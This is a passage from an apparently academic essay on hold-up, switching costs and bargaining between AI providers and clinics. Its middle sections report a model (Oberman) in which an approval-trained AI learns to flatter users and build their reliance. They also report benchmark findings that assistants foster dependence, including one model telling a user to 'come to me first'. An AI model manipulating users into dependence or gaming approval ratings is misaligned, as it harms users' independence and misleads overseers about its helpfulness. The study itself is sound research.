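A clinic that expects hold-up may invest less in making the system more useful. Suppose it spends i on adapting its records and procedures to the system. These changes add 4√i to the value it gets from the system but would be worth nothing elsewhere. The clinic has already spent the money when it bargains with the provider over the added value.

Together they gain 4√i − i, which is largest when i = 4. The clinic then spends 4 to create 8, a net gain of 4. But if the provider takes half of the added value, the clinic's own gain is

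2√i − i

which is largest when i = 1. At that level the added value is 4. The clinic gets 2 of it and has spent 1, the provider gets 2, and the net gain for both together is 3 instead of 4. Had the clinic spent the efficient amount, its half share would only have returned its money.

The loss is smaller when the clinic can keep some of the improvement after switching to a rival system. If it would keep half of the added value, it has that half as a fallback and gets half of the rest, so its share is three quarters. It then invests 2.25, and the joint gain is 3.75. Easier switching can therefore make users more willing to adapt to a system.

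Ownership also affects whether people invest in skills that depend on an asset. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, define ownership as the power to exclude others from the asset. In their example, a yacht's chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that will be worth 240 to one rich passenger. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need the agreement of both the skipper and the passenger, so he expects only a third of the value, 80, and doesn't learn the cuisine. If the passenger owns the yacht, the chef needs only the passenger's agreement, because skippers are easy to replace. He then learns the cuisine because he expects half the value, 120, which is more than he spends.

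A provider that runs an AI system on its own computers is in the skipper's position, but is much harder to replace. If a clinic's improvement also needs the other clinic's cooperation, three parties may share the return, which further reduces the incentive to invest. This is an argument for users to own a shared system jointly. But Grossman and Hart point out in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* that when one party buys the control rights that a contract leaves unassigned, the other party loses them, which distorts its behaviour too. A provider without control might spend less on improving the system, and for most AI systems that spending probably matters more than anything one clinic does to its records.

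These arguments assume that users anticipate the later bargain. If they don't, they may adopt too fast. Suppose clinic A can save 12 once by closing its department. If the parties equally split the gain from continuing, closing raises A's annual fee by 17, from 3 to 20. A clinic that looks ahead would keep its department, but one that considers only this year's fee would close it and within a year lose more than it saved.

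Keeping the department has a cost, however. If the system never fails and A never leaves, the department produces nothing, and the extra 17 is only a transfer from A to the provider. Closing the department would leave A and the provider 12 better off in total. Klein and colleagues describe the same waste when a publisher pays for standby presses that would not otherwise be worth having. Hold-up therefore harms careless users directly and makes careful ones spend money on protection.

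### Low prices first, high prices later

A switching cost is what a user must spend or lose to move to an alternative. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, explains that when customers face these costs, firms tend to offer bargains to win them and charge them more once they are locked in. Providers can reply that this need not exploit customers, because strong enough competition for new customers forces providers to give up the later profit in advance through the initial bargains.

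The simplest model in Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, supports them. Two identical firms sell to one customer over two periods, at costs c1 and c2, and cannot commit to future prices. Switching costs the customer s. In the second period the firm that made the first sale can charge just under c2 + s, since the customer would have to pay s to take the rival's offer of c2. Both firms foresee this profit of s and compete for it, which drives the first price down to c1 − s. The customer pays

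(c1 − s) + (c2 + s) = c1 + c2

in total, as it would with no switching cost. With costs of 20 in each period and a switching cost of 15, the prices are 5 and 35 instead of 20 and 20. The customer needn't even understand what is happening, because the firms' competition protects it.

That protection weakens when the firms' costs differ. Suppose one firm's second-period cost will be 10 and the other's 20, with everything else unchanged. Each firm can later charge its customers up to its rival's cost plus the switching cost, which is 20 + 15 = 35 for the low-cost firm but only 10 + 15 = 25 for the high-cost firm. The high-cost firm expects a later profit of 5, so it can cut its first price to 15. A short-sighted customer joins the low-cost firm for anything just below 15 and pays about 50 altogether. A customer who looks ahead joins it only if its first price is no more than 5, which matches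 the high-cost firm's total of 40. Farrell and Klemperer note that expectations matter in such cases, and here short-sightedness costs the customer about 10.

The entry price also won't include a discount for a later profit that nobody expects, as when neither A nor the provider foresees that A will close its department. Even if they foresee it, the discount may be impractically large. To compensate A in advance for a single year at a fee of 40 instead of 6, the provider would have to give it 34. That is more than three times the highest fee A would have paid at entry, so the provider would have to pay A to join. Farrell and Klemperer point out that very low introductory prices can attract customers who leave when the offer ends. Firms may also spend the expected profit on advertising, which doesn't benefit the customers who will pay the higher price.

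Competing providers pass their expected later profits back as a discount to whoever makes the early choice. This is fair to later buyers only if they made that choice themselves. The head office of a hospital group, for example, might take a cheap first contract and leave its clinics to pay for the renewal out of their own budgets. A government could similarly leave the later costs to its successors.

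Klemperer says that most theoretical models find that switching costs raise firms' profits overall, but that there was little convincing empirical evidence for this and only limited support from laboratory experiments. Even where early discounts repay users in full, a provider may not have kept a no-worse-off guarantee, because a customer who pays 5 and then 35 may be no worse off over the two periods combined but much worse off in the second.

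### What AI users can take with them

Users can easily copy some of what ties them to an AI provider. A clinic can usually download its documents and keep the examples it used for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a user's own data). But if the model is closed, the clinic doesn't receive the fine-tuned version, so it must pay to train another one elsewhere. An assistant's memory of past work may be of little use in a different system. Agent workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of steps with other software, often depend on instructions and checks that staff have adjusted to the way one model behaves. These workflows may run on a new model immediately but still need months of testing before a hospital can trust them.

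The technical connection to a model has become easier to change. Google's documentation explains how to call its Gemini models through OpenAI's software libraries by changing three lines of code. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to data and tools, and OpenAI adopted it in March 2025. A clinic that builds its connections to this standard doesn't have to rebuild all of them when it switches models. For simple tasks, the switching cost may now be close to zero.

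Users can also lose access without choosing to leave. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models. Windsurf makes programming tools, and OpenAI was reportedly buying it at the time. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had received less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Two months later OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it to paying users within days after many users complained. Developers who used GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface never lost access.

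In both cases, the provider used the power to exclude that Hart and Moore treat as the essence of ownership. Neither company was demanding a higher fee, so this was not hold-up. The cases also show that two users of the same model can have different protection, depending on their terms of access.

Price changes are harder to interpret. When Gemini 2.5 Flash left preview in June 2025, Google doubled the input price from $0.15 to $0.30 per million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. It also replaced two output prices, $0.60 with reasoning off and $3.50 with it on, with a single price of $2.50. Output became about four times as expensive for users who had left reasoning off and cheaper for those who had it on. A low preview price followed by a higher one resembles the pattern in the switching-cost models, but it is evidence of hold-up only if switching costs kept users from leaving,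 and many could have moved to a competitor.

The European Union's Data Act, adopted in 2023 and applicable since 12 September 2025, aims to make it easier to switch providers of "data processing services", which include cloud computing and much of the software delivered through it. As adopted, it lets a customer start switching with at most two months' notice. The provider must normally complete the move within a further 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. Until 12 January 2027, the provider may charge no more than its own costs for the switch, and after that date it may not charge for switching.

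The Act gives customers a right to export the data they put in and the data their use generates, except for material protected by the provider's intellectual property or trade secrets. This exception could cover a fine-tuned model. Providers of basic computing infrastructure must also take reasonable steps to help a customer get comparable results from a new supplier. Providers of finished software have a narrower duty to offer open interfaces and export data in a usable format.

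Rules like these could lower the highest fee the provider can charge clinic A from 40 to 12, if a rival system exists. They would not help the clinic if every suitable system became unavailable at once.

### How partners react to a stronger fallback

A could also try to lower its fee by rebuilding part of its department. Morita and Servátka (2018), in *Investment in Outside Options as Opportunistic Behavior*, tested how people respond to such a move. They paired 202 students as buyers and sellers and gave each pair 100 tokens to divide. The seller could first spend 10 tokens of her own on an outside option worth 25, 35 or 65, depending on the group. The buyer then made a single offer. If the seller refused it, the buyer got nothing and the seller got the value of any outside option she had bought.

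If both cared only about money, a seller with no outside option would be offered nothing and one with an option of 65 would be offered 65, so every seller should buy. In fact 44% bought the option worth 25, 57% the one worth 35 and 84% the one worth 65. Buyers' average offers were also much less sensitive to the option than the theory predicts:

| Value of option | Average offer if the seller bought it | Average offer if she did not |
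|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 38 |
| 35 | 44 | 38 |
| 65 | 56 | 45 |

A seller who didn't buy also kept her 10 tokens, so accepting the average offer gave her 48 in the first two groups, more than the 40 or 44 she could expect after buying. Buying the option worth 65 left her better off, because she could refuse any lower offer and still have 65, compared with 55 if she hadn't bought it. But a third of the sellers who bought it refused their offers, which left their partners with nothing and wasted much of the 100.

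A second experiment separated the effect of having a strong option from the effect of choosing one. Buyers offered an average of 58 to sellers who had chosen the option worth 65, and 65 to sellers who had been given it at random by a computer. They also offered more to sellers who had decided not to buy an option (34) than to those the computer had given none (26). Some buyers apparently resented sellers who tried to gain an advantage and rewarded those who did not.

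If A only half rebuilds its department, it might therefore lose money and goodwill without lowering the fee it pays by much, while a department good enough to let A leave the provider could pay for itself. However, the students met only once and anonymously, and Morita and Servátka caution that managers acting for their firms may react less strongly. The outside option in the experiment was also useful only as a threat, whereas a clinic's own radiologists can read scans when the system is down.

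## When the system or its provider gains from weakening alternatives

In the previous section, the provider could charge clinic A up to 40 a year because A had closed its department. A lost that alternative as a side effect of using the system, not because of anything the provider did to cause the closure. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a similar side effect in individuals, who did worse and gave up more often after losing access to an AI than people who had never used it.

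A provider may also weaken its customers' alternatives on purpose, because it can charge more when they have nowhere else to go. And a system may make people dependent without anyone at the provider wanting it to, because its training rewards responses that build dependence. The remedy depends on the cause. A provider that weakens its customers' alternatives by accident may be glad to add practice sessions without AI, while one that profits from their dependence has a reason not to. If the training reward is the cause, the provider may not know there is a problem.

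### The incentive under an exit baseline

Suppose a guarantee promises each clinic at least its exit baseline, e. The system is worth 50 a year to a clinic, so the highest fee that keeps the promise is

50 − e

For every unit by which the provider weakens a clinic's alternative, it can leave the clinic one unit less and charge up to one unit more. If it cut clinic B's exit baseline from 44 to 34, it could charge B up to 16 instead of 6. B would still count as protected, because the amount the provider must leave it would also fall by 10.

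The provider would spend up to 10 a year to bring this about. If it spent 8, it would gain 2 and B would lose 10, leaving the two 8 worse off together. If they split the gain from continuing equally, as in the Nash solution, the change is worth half as much to the provider, but the incentive remains. The clinics have a similar incentive against each other. B's share of their joint 100 rose from 50 to 67 once A could earn only 10 alone, so B stood to gain from encouraging A to close its department.

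A fixed baseline limits how much the provider can gain by weakening B's alternative. If B is guaranteed its entry baseline of 40, the fee can never exceed 10. B could earn 44 by leaving, so the fee is currently limited to 6. The provider would gain 4 by reducing B's alternative to 40, and nothing by reducing it further.

### Making alternatives expensive or scarce

Economists have studied several ways for a firm to profit from worsening other people's options. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) summarises one proposed by Steven Salop and David Scheffman, known as raising rivals' costs. A dominant firm buys more than it needs of a scarce input its rivals depend on, which drives up the price. The firm profits if it gains enough business from rivals facing higher costs to cover its own added costs.

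A clinic's own department competes with the provider in the same sense. Suppose the provider hires so many radiologists to check its system's readings that radiologists' pay rises everywhere, adding 6 a year to the cost of running a department. A clinic that could have earned 44 without the system can now earn only 38, so the highest fee it would pay for the system rises from 6 to 12. With 50 such clinics, the provider could collect up to 300 more a year, which might well cover the extra wages.

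In this case the never-joined baseline gives less protection than the entry baseline, because a clinic that had never joined would also pay the higher wages. Its never-joined baseline therefore falls to 38 as well, unless the estimate also excludes the effects of the provider's conduct.

A provider can also keep rivals out by signing exclusive contracts with the customers those rivals would need. Rasmusen and his co-authors describe a market with 100 customers in which a new seller must serve at least 15 to reach the lowest cost per unit. If 86 customers have promised to buy only from the existing seller, 14 remain, so the new seller does not enter.

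Economists of the Chicago School had argued that such contracts could not be profitable. In one of the paper's examples, a monopoly price costs each customer 14 but earns the seller only 10, because customers also give up some purchases that would have benefited both sides. The seller would lose money by paying 14 for a promise worth 10. This argument works if any single customer can bring in the rival by refusing to sign. But if the rival needs 15 customers, a customer who expects everyone else to sign loses nothing by signing too, because the rival will stay away either way. All 100 customers may then sign without being paid. If they expect each other to refuse, none signs and the rival enters.

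The harm arises because each signature hurts the other customers, an effect that Gratz and Reisinger (2011), in *Can Naked Exclusion Be Procompetitive*, call a negative externality. The seller can exploit this effect by paying some customers and not others. Suppose the seller needs 90 signatures and approaches customers one at a time. Paying 14 for each signature would cost 1,260, more than the 1,000 it would earn as a monopolist. But once it has paid 70 customers a total of 980, it needs only 20 more signatures. It would pay 280 for those if it had to, because keeping the rival out is worth 300 in profit from the 30 customers who have not yet signed. Those 30 know they cannot stop it, so they sign for nothing, and the seller spends 980 to earn 1,000. Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston later developed this strategy as "divide and conquer".

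If the rival AI system that clinic A could switch to needs a minimum number of clinics to cover its development costs, the existing provider can keep the rival out by signing enough other clinics to exclusive contracts like these. A's exit baseline then falls from 38 to 10, and the highest fee it would pay rises from 12 to 40, although nothing has changed at A. In an earlier example, an independent firm of radiologists closed because too many clinics happened to leave it, and a provider could use exclusive contracts to produce the same result deliberately.

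Such cases may be uncommon. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000), replying to Segal and Whinston, stressed that exclusive contracts normally cost too much to be a profitable way to shut out a rival, and that they work only under limited conditions, such as when production must reach a minimum scale to be efficient. That condition seems plausible for medical AI, where much of the cost comes before the first sale.

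Customers may also be able to resist. Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion*, tested these contracts in an experiment that let some groups of buyers talk to each other. When the seller had to make every buyer the same offer, communication made exclusion less likely and the offers more generous. When the seller could treat buyers differently, it responded to communication with divide-and-conquer offers. Clinics that talk to each other before signing would therefore be safer if the provider had to offer them all the same terms.

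### Charging customers who receive nothing

A seller can also leave a buyer worse off for refusing by threatening to sell to someone else. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) studies the sale of an item that harms the other buyers when one of them gets it. A buyer who stays away does not just keep what he had, as he would in most auction models. His position depends on who buys the item in his absence, so the seller's rules determine his outside option.

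Their main example is Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared that other countries would acquire them. In 1994 Ukraine received $350 million from the United States towards dismantling its nuclear weapons and the same amount in economic aid. Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of debt.

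The clinics could face a similar threat. Suppose each earns 40 a year, and the provider has developed a booking tool that it will license to only one clinic. The tool is worth 5 to the clinic that gets it and costs the other 20 in lost patients. The provider offers both clinics the same deal. If both accept, each pays 19 and neither gets the tool. If only one accepts, that clinic gets the tool for 4. If both refuse, the provider keeps the tool off the market.

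| | B accepts | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | A 21, B 21 | A 41, B 20 |
| A refuses | A 20, B 41 | A 40, B 40 |

Each clinic does better by accepting, whatever the other does, so both accept and the provider collects 38 without supplying anything. It could have earned at most 25 by selling the tool, which is the difference to a clinic between holding the licence and seeing its competitor hold it. Jehiel and his co-authors prove more generally that when the harm to others is large enough compared with the item's value to a buyer, the seller earns most by taking payments and keeping the item.

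Each clinic ends up with 21, which is 1 more than it would get by refusing alone, so the participation constraint holds. But each is 19 worse off than before the provider made its offer. An entry baseline of 40 or a binding agreement between the clinics to refuse would rule out the deal, though competition law might forbid such an agreement. Jehiel and colleagues assume that the seller can commit to its threats, but in this example the provider wouldn't need to, because it would earn 4 by selling the tool to the one clinic that accepts.

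### When the training reward rises with reliance

Developers commonly train AI assistants partly on people's ratings of their responses. If people who rely on an assistant also rate it more highly, responses that build reliance will earn more reward over time, even if nobody at the provider intended this. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) calculates when a system that maximises such ratings would build reliance.

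In the model, reliance is the fraction ε of a person's behaviour that follows the system's advice. A driver might begin by checking an assistant's directions and a year later follow every turn without thinking. From one round of conversation to the next, reliance changes from ε to

(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where δ is the share of existing reliance that fades each round and η measures how strongly the system's message builds new reliance. The factor 1 − ε means that reliance grows more slowly as it approaches its maximum.

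In each round the system sends either the most helpful answer, which adds nothing to reliance, or an engaging or flattering message that is slightly less useful and builds reliance at rate η. The system's reward is the user's approval, which depends on the quality of the message and on reliance. Reliance adds αε to approval because people who already defer to the system question its answers less. Sending the less useful message lowers approval by c in that round.

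The system therefore gives up c now for more approval later, much as a provider may charge a low price first and a high one afterwards. If the user starts with no reliance, the message raises ε by η in the next round, which adds αη to approval. A fraction 1 − δ of this gain survives into each further round. The discount factor γ is the weight that the reward gives to approval one round later compared with approval now. The total later gain is

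γαη / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

and it is larger than c when

γ > c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

With α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and no fading, the threshold discount factor is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. At a discount factor of 0.9, the system always gives the most helpful answer. At 0.95, a message that initially lowers approval by 0.1 eventually adds back 0.19 after discounting, so the system gains by building reliance.

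The system's best policy also depends on the length of the relationship. Suppose the discount factor is 0.95 but reliance resets to zero at the end of each session. In a 15-round session, a reliance-building message in the first round increases later reward by about 0.097, slightly less than the reward the system gives up by sending it. In a 16-round session, the increase is about 0.102, slightly more than the system gives up. One extra round therefore changes the best policy, even though the model and its reward are the same.

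If the relationship has no end, the system builds reliance for 64 rounds, then stops because too little room is left for further messages to be worth sending. By then, the user follows the advice about 47% of the time. A system with a discount factor of 0.99 would continue until the user followed it about 90% of the time. Oberman contrasts this with Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's economic model of addiction, in which impatience makes consumers more likely to become addicted. Here the system makes the plan, and patience makes it more likely to build reliance.

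These numbers are illustrative, and small changes to them can reverse the result. If 5% of reliance faded each round, the threshold would rise to about 0.952, and a system with a discount factor of 0.95 would stop building reliance. Halving α has the same effect. But if reliance-building messages don't reduce approval, the threshold is zero, and any weight on the future is enough for the system to build reliance. The model also solves for the system's best policy, which actual training may not find.

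Oberman uses an entry baseline, measuring the user's loss against what the same person could achieve at the start without the system. The model leaves out atrophy, so users' own judgement stays as good as ever however much they rely on the system. It therefore explains why a system might encourage people to defer to it, but not how far their exit baseline would fall as a result. Oberman notes that atrophy would add to the loss. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, described earlier, a learner's skill does decline as she delegates more.

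### How real assistants behave

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. AI models graded each conversation for reliance, from none to severe. "Moderate" meant that the user had difficulty functioning without AI, and "severe" meant that the user could not. The study found 3,850 conversations at these two levels, well under 1% of the total. Some of these users consulted Claude before doing almost anything, even to decide whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of the 3,850 conversations, the user had no other sources of support or had rejected them.

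The study also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. It flagged those in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for the user or take over personal decisions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were below average when users showed signs, often expressions of regret, that they had acted against their own values or wishes.

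This gives some support to the idea that ratings can reward dependence, but it doesn't measure α, because the study did not compare the ratings of more and less reliant users. If anything, it bears on c, the approval that Oberman assumes a reliance-building message loses at first. These ratings suggest that such a message may sometimes lose no approval, or even gain some. The people who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

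Sharma and colleagues then tested a preference model, which predicts the responses people will prefer and supplies a reward during training. They generated 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference. Selecting the response that the model scored highest made little difference to how often the assistant encouraged such deference, so this reward did not push the assistant towards dependence but did little to discourage it.

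The study counts a loss of skill as disempowerment only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost nothing by this measure. But their exit baseline might be much lower if the GPS provider began to charge for it.

Benchmarks test how assistants respond when a user invites dependence. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 48,540 conversations with simulated users. The models avoided behaviours that encourage emotional dependence in 35.0% of the relevant tests, and avoided doing the user's thinking in 22.9%. In one case, a simulated student asked Claude Sonnet 5 for help with a psychology paper. The model first asked for the student's ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay.

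The models avoided inviting the user to continue or come back in only 1.7% of tests, the lowest of these scores, but that figure comes from a single criterion and about 60 conversations. Criteria of this kind can also be very strict. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), another benchmark, counts cliffhangers and remarks that make users feel guilty about having been away, but also "I'm here whenever you need me", which would not seem manipulative from a receptionist. The simulated users in ImpactBench also had instructions to persist and change tactics when a model resisted, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary users meet these behaviours.

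Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026), in *CoMPASS*, compared conversations in which a simulated user became steadily more attached and dependent with otherwise similar ones in which the user did not. They tested eight models available in April 2026, in conversations of up to 12 turns. When the user's dependence, attachment and habit of treating the model as a person increased together, all the models except two Claude models encouraged these tendencies significantly more than in the comparison conversations. One version of Grok, xAI's assistant, told a user to "come to me first" because it was always available and asking it would save time compared with asking other people.

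The sizes of these effects depend heavily on which model scores the conversations. Claude Sonnet 4 was the main judge and also played the user, which might have favoured other Claude models. When GPT-5.2 scored the same conversations, only four of the eight models showed a significant increase, and the ratio of the highest average score to the lowest fell from 7.1 to 2.4. The two judges still ranked the models in almost the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the effect sizes.

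These tests measure what assistants say to users. They do not show that any provider wanted to create dependence or that users' alternatives became worse.

### What restrains providers and systems

Differences between models suggest that developers can reduce the problem. In *CoMPASS*, larger and smaller models from the same provider behaved more like each other than like models of similar size from other providers. The most likely explanation is later training, when developers shape how a model treats its users. In ImpactBench, Claude Sonnet 5 avoided encouraging emotional dependence in 59.7% of tests, compared with a ten-model average of 35.0%.

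In Oberman's model, the most direct remedy is a reward that does not increase with reliance (α = 0). The system then never gains from building reliance, whatever the discount factor. A developer could move toward this by measuring how well users do without the assistant and including the result in the reward. A provider would have to accept some loss of approval if users preferred the more flattering responses.

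Competition can help if customers know what to look for. A clinic that expects to depend on its supplier has reason to prefer one that keeps the clinic's radiologists in practice, and might pay more for it. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues publish their results on a website with summaries modelled on nutrition labels, which makes such comparisons easier. But if customers choose an assistant by how pleasant it is to use, competition may reward the responses that make them dependent.

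Reputation can protect existing customers too. If the provider raises A's fee from 6 to 40, it gains 34 a year. But if four other clinics that would each have paid 10 hear about this and decide not to join, the provider loses 40. A provider that cannot raise fees without scaring off new customers also gains less from weakening its existing customers' alternatives. This restraint is strongest while the provider is still growing, because once most clinics have joined, it has few new customers left to lose.

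## Bargaining when today's agreement changes tomorrow's fallback

A provider or a partner gains from someone's weak alternatives only if those alternatives affect the deal. When clinic A could earn 10 by leaving and clinic B could earn 44, the Nash solution gave A 33 and B 67. Under this solution, B's better alternative raises its share even if B will never use it. Another theory of bargaining gives each clinic 50 in the same position.

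### When a threat to leave counts

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, criticise economists for treating outside options as disagreement payoffs. They analyse bargaining move by move and conclude that an outside option changes the deal only if a party would otherwise do better by leaving. Economists call this the outside option principle.

Suppose the clinics take turns proposing a split, and neither earns anything until they agree. Delay hurts both equally, so without outside options they would settle on about 50 each. If B threatens to leave unless it gets 67, A can still hold out for 50, because B would earn only 44 elsewhere and would rather accept 50. A can't credibly threaten to leave either, since it would earn only 10 elsewhere, so the split stays at 50 each. If B could earn 56 elsewhere, A would have to offer it 56 and would keep 44.

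The result depends on what the clinics earn during a dispute. If the system shuts down and each clinic relies on its own staff, B earns 44 a year and A earns 10. B can then hold out more easily than A, and the split returns to 33 for A and 67 for B. A contract that kept the system running during disputes would remove this pressure on A to settle without rebuilding any of its lost capacity.

The principle doesn't always favour the dependent party, as A's bargain with the provider shows. The system is worth 50 a year to each clinic, so an even split would leave a clinic 25. Under the principle, a clinic keeps the larger of 25 and what it could earn by leaving.

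| Clinic | Earnings if it leaves | Keeps under the Nash solution | Keeps under the outside option principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| With its own department | 44 | 47 | 44 |
| Without a department, but with a rival system | 38 | 44 | 38 |
| With neither | 10 | 30 | 25 |

Losing both alternatives leaves a clinic 17 units worse off under the Nash solution and 19 under the principle. Under the principle, the clinic loses one unit for each unit its alternative falls from 44 to 25, and nothing more below 25. A provider therefore has a stronger reason to weaken a good alternative than the Nash solution implies, but no reason to weaken a poor one further.

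In an experiment by Binmore and his co-authors, the outside option principle predicted outcomes better than the usual Nash calculation did.

### How much of their advantage people use

Later experiments have measured how much a better fallback raises someone's share. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, had 176 students at the University of Aberdeen bargain in pairs over £10. Each student first earned a fallback by converting strings of letters into numbers, at 15p a string, and some got longer strings so that the fallbacks would differ. In one version, both students named a demand at the same time and received their fallbacks if the demands added up to more than £10. In the other, they had two minutes to exchange proposals.

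The standard bargaining solutions all predict that a gap of £1 between two people's fallbacks will produce a gap of £1 between their shares. The students who reached agreement showed a smaller effect:

| | Neither fallback above £5 | One fallback above £5 |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous demands | 25% of the predicted effect | 72% |
| Two minutes of proposals | 68% | 87% |

Only the 87% figure was statistically compatible with the full effect. Much of the shortfall came from the appeal of equal splits. When neither fallback was above £5, 42% of the agreements reached through proposals were equal. When one student's fallback was above £5, an equal split would have paid that student less than the fallback, and the share of equal agreements fell to 8%. In the earlier experiments that Anbarci and Feltovich review, the effect was between about 40% and 88% of the predicted size.

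These results fall between the two theories' predictions. Fallbacks worth less than half the total had a weaker effect, as the outside option principle suggests, but they still had some effect. If the clinics behaved like the students who exchanged proposals, the gap of 34 between their exit baselines would produce a gap of about 23 between their shares, with 39 for A and 61 for B. A would lose 11 to B instead of the 17 that the Nash solution implies. Students with £10 at stake are only a rough guide to hospital boards, which may press an advantage harder.

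### When each division sets the next fallback

In these theories and experiments, the fallbacks are fixed before bargaining starts. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studies bargaining in which each agreement changes the fallbacks for the next one. In his model, two states repeatedly divide a territory, and a state with more land is more likely to win a war.

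In each round, state 1 chooses the share x it will hold. State 2 either accepts the remaining 1 − x or goes to war, and the winner of a war takes everything permanently. State 1's probability of winning, p, depends on the share it held in the previous round, because it hasn't had time to turn new land into military strength. War reduces state 2's payoff by c. Both states discount the next round by the factor β.

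State 1 takes as much as it can without provoking a war, so it leaves state 2 indifferent between fighting and accepting. If state 2 values land in proportion to its size, the condition is

(1 − p(xₜ₋₁)) / (1 − β) − c = (1 − xₜ) + β[(1 − p(xₜ)) / (1 − β) − c]

The left side is the value to state 2 of fighting now. On the right, state 2 enjoys its land for one round and then faces the same choice with new odds. State 1 will again leave it indifferent, so the next round is worth exactly what fighting would be worth then. The condition simplifies to

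(1 − β)xₜ + βp(xₜ) = p(xₜ₋₁) + c(1 − β)²

Let β be 0.9 and c be 0.5, which is half of what the whole territory yields in a round. State 1 starts with 70% of the land. Consider a flat power function, p = 0.25 + 0.5x, and a steep one, p = 1.5x − 0.25, which stops rising when it reaches 1. Under the flat function state 1 begins with a 60% chance of winning a war, and the condition becomes

0.225 + 0.55x = 0.605

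so its next share is 69.1%. Under the steep function it begins with an 80% chance, and the condition becomes

1.45x − 0.225 = 0.805

so its next share is 71.0%. Repeating the calculation gives these shares for state 1:

| Round | Flat power function | Steep power function |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 69.1% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 68.3% | 72.1% |
| 3 | 67.5% | 73.2% |
| 10 | 63.9% | 82.1% |
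| Eventually | 60% | 100% |

With the flat function, state 2 holds 30% of the land but would win a war 40% of the time. It has good reason to fight, so state 1 gives up some land to prevent a war. Each transfer narrows the gap between state 2's chance of winning and its share of the land, and the transfers shrink towards zero as state 1's share approaches 60%. Fearon calls a division stable if state 1 would keep choosing it once the states reach it. With the flat function, the division of land converges to the stable one from almost any starting point.

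With the steep function, state 2 holds 30% of the land but would win only 20% of the time. State 1 can therefore take a little more land, which weakens state 2 further and lets state 1 take still more, until state 2 disappears in round 12. Here too, there is a division that would last if undisturbed, with 40% for state 1, but a small move away from it in either direction keeps growing.

State 2 concedes gradually because no single slice of land is worth a war. But it anticipates later demands, so it resists more than it would if land had no effect on power. This slows its losses but doesn't stop them. If p(x) = x, so that each state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, state 1 gains only half a percentage point a round. If state 1's chance of winning were fixed at its starting share, it would gain five points at once.

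No war occurs on these paths, because state 1 can always find a demand that state 2 prefers to fighting. There may be no such demand if a small concession causes a large jump in power. Suppose each state holds half the land, with a river between them, and state 1 would win a war 60% of the time. Gaining any land on the far bank would raise its chance to 90%. After costs, fighting now is worth as much to state 1 as holding 55% of the land for good, and as much to state 2 as holding 35%. State 1 would therefore rather fight than keep half. State 2 would rather fight than give up a single field, because its odds would then be so much worse that its future would be worth less than 10% of the land.

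Both states would be better off with a permanent division of 57% and 43%. But once state 1 had crossed the river, it would gain by demanding more, and nothing can hold it to a promise to keep the original division. The war happens because of this limited commitment, even though both states know all the facts.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that this breakdown needs a larger jump in power than Fearon's model suggests. In Fearon's model, even a tiny jump can cause a war if the states are patient enough, because the losses from war become negligible compared with an endless future. If war instead destroys a fixed fraction of everything the states could divide, the losses remain large however patient the states are. If that fraction is a fifth, one state's probability of winning must jump by about 25 percentage points to make war certain. More generally, Powell shows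 that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one round than the parties save by avoiding a fight.

One concession doesn't always lead to more. In *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei 2025), each division becomes the default for the next round, and a player can pay a small cost to commit to a demand. If the demands are incompatible, both players get nothing in that round and the default stays the same. Pei proves that patient players can settle on demanding half in almost every round. By paying to insist on half, a player keeps the other from taking everything, which would become the next default. The model also allows other outcomes, so a fair division is possible but not guaranteed.

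### From territory to dependence

The clinics could follow a similar path if a clinic that receives less from the shared system also spends less on its own department. Suppose they use the Nash solution to divide 100 each year, without considering later years. B's fallback stays at 40, but A's has fallen from 40 to 36, so A receives 48 instead of 50.

If each unit by which A's share falls short of 50 lowers its next fallback by one unit below 40, A's shares run 48, 49, 49.5 and move back toward 50. If each missing unit lowers the next fallback by three, the shares run 48, 47, 45.5, 43.25 and keep falling. The threshold is two units because, under the Nash solution, A's share changes by half as much as its fallback. Whether a small early loss shrinks or grows therefore depends on how sensitive A's department is to its budget.

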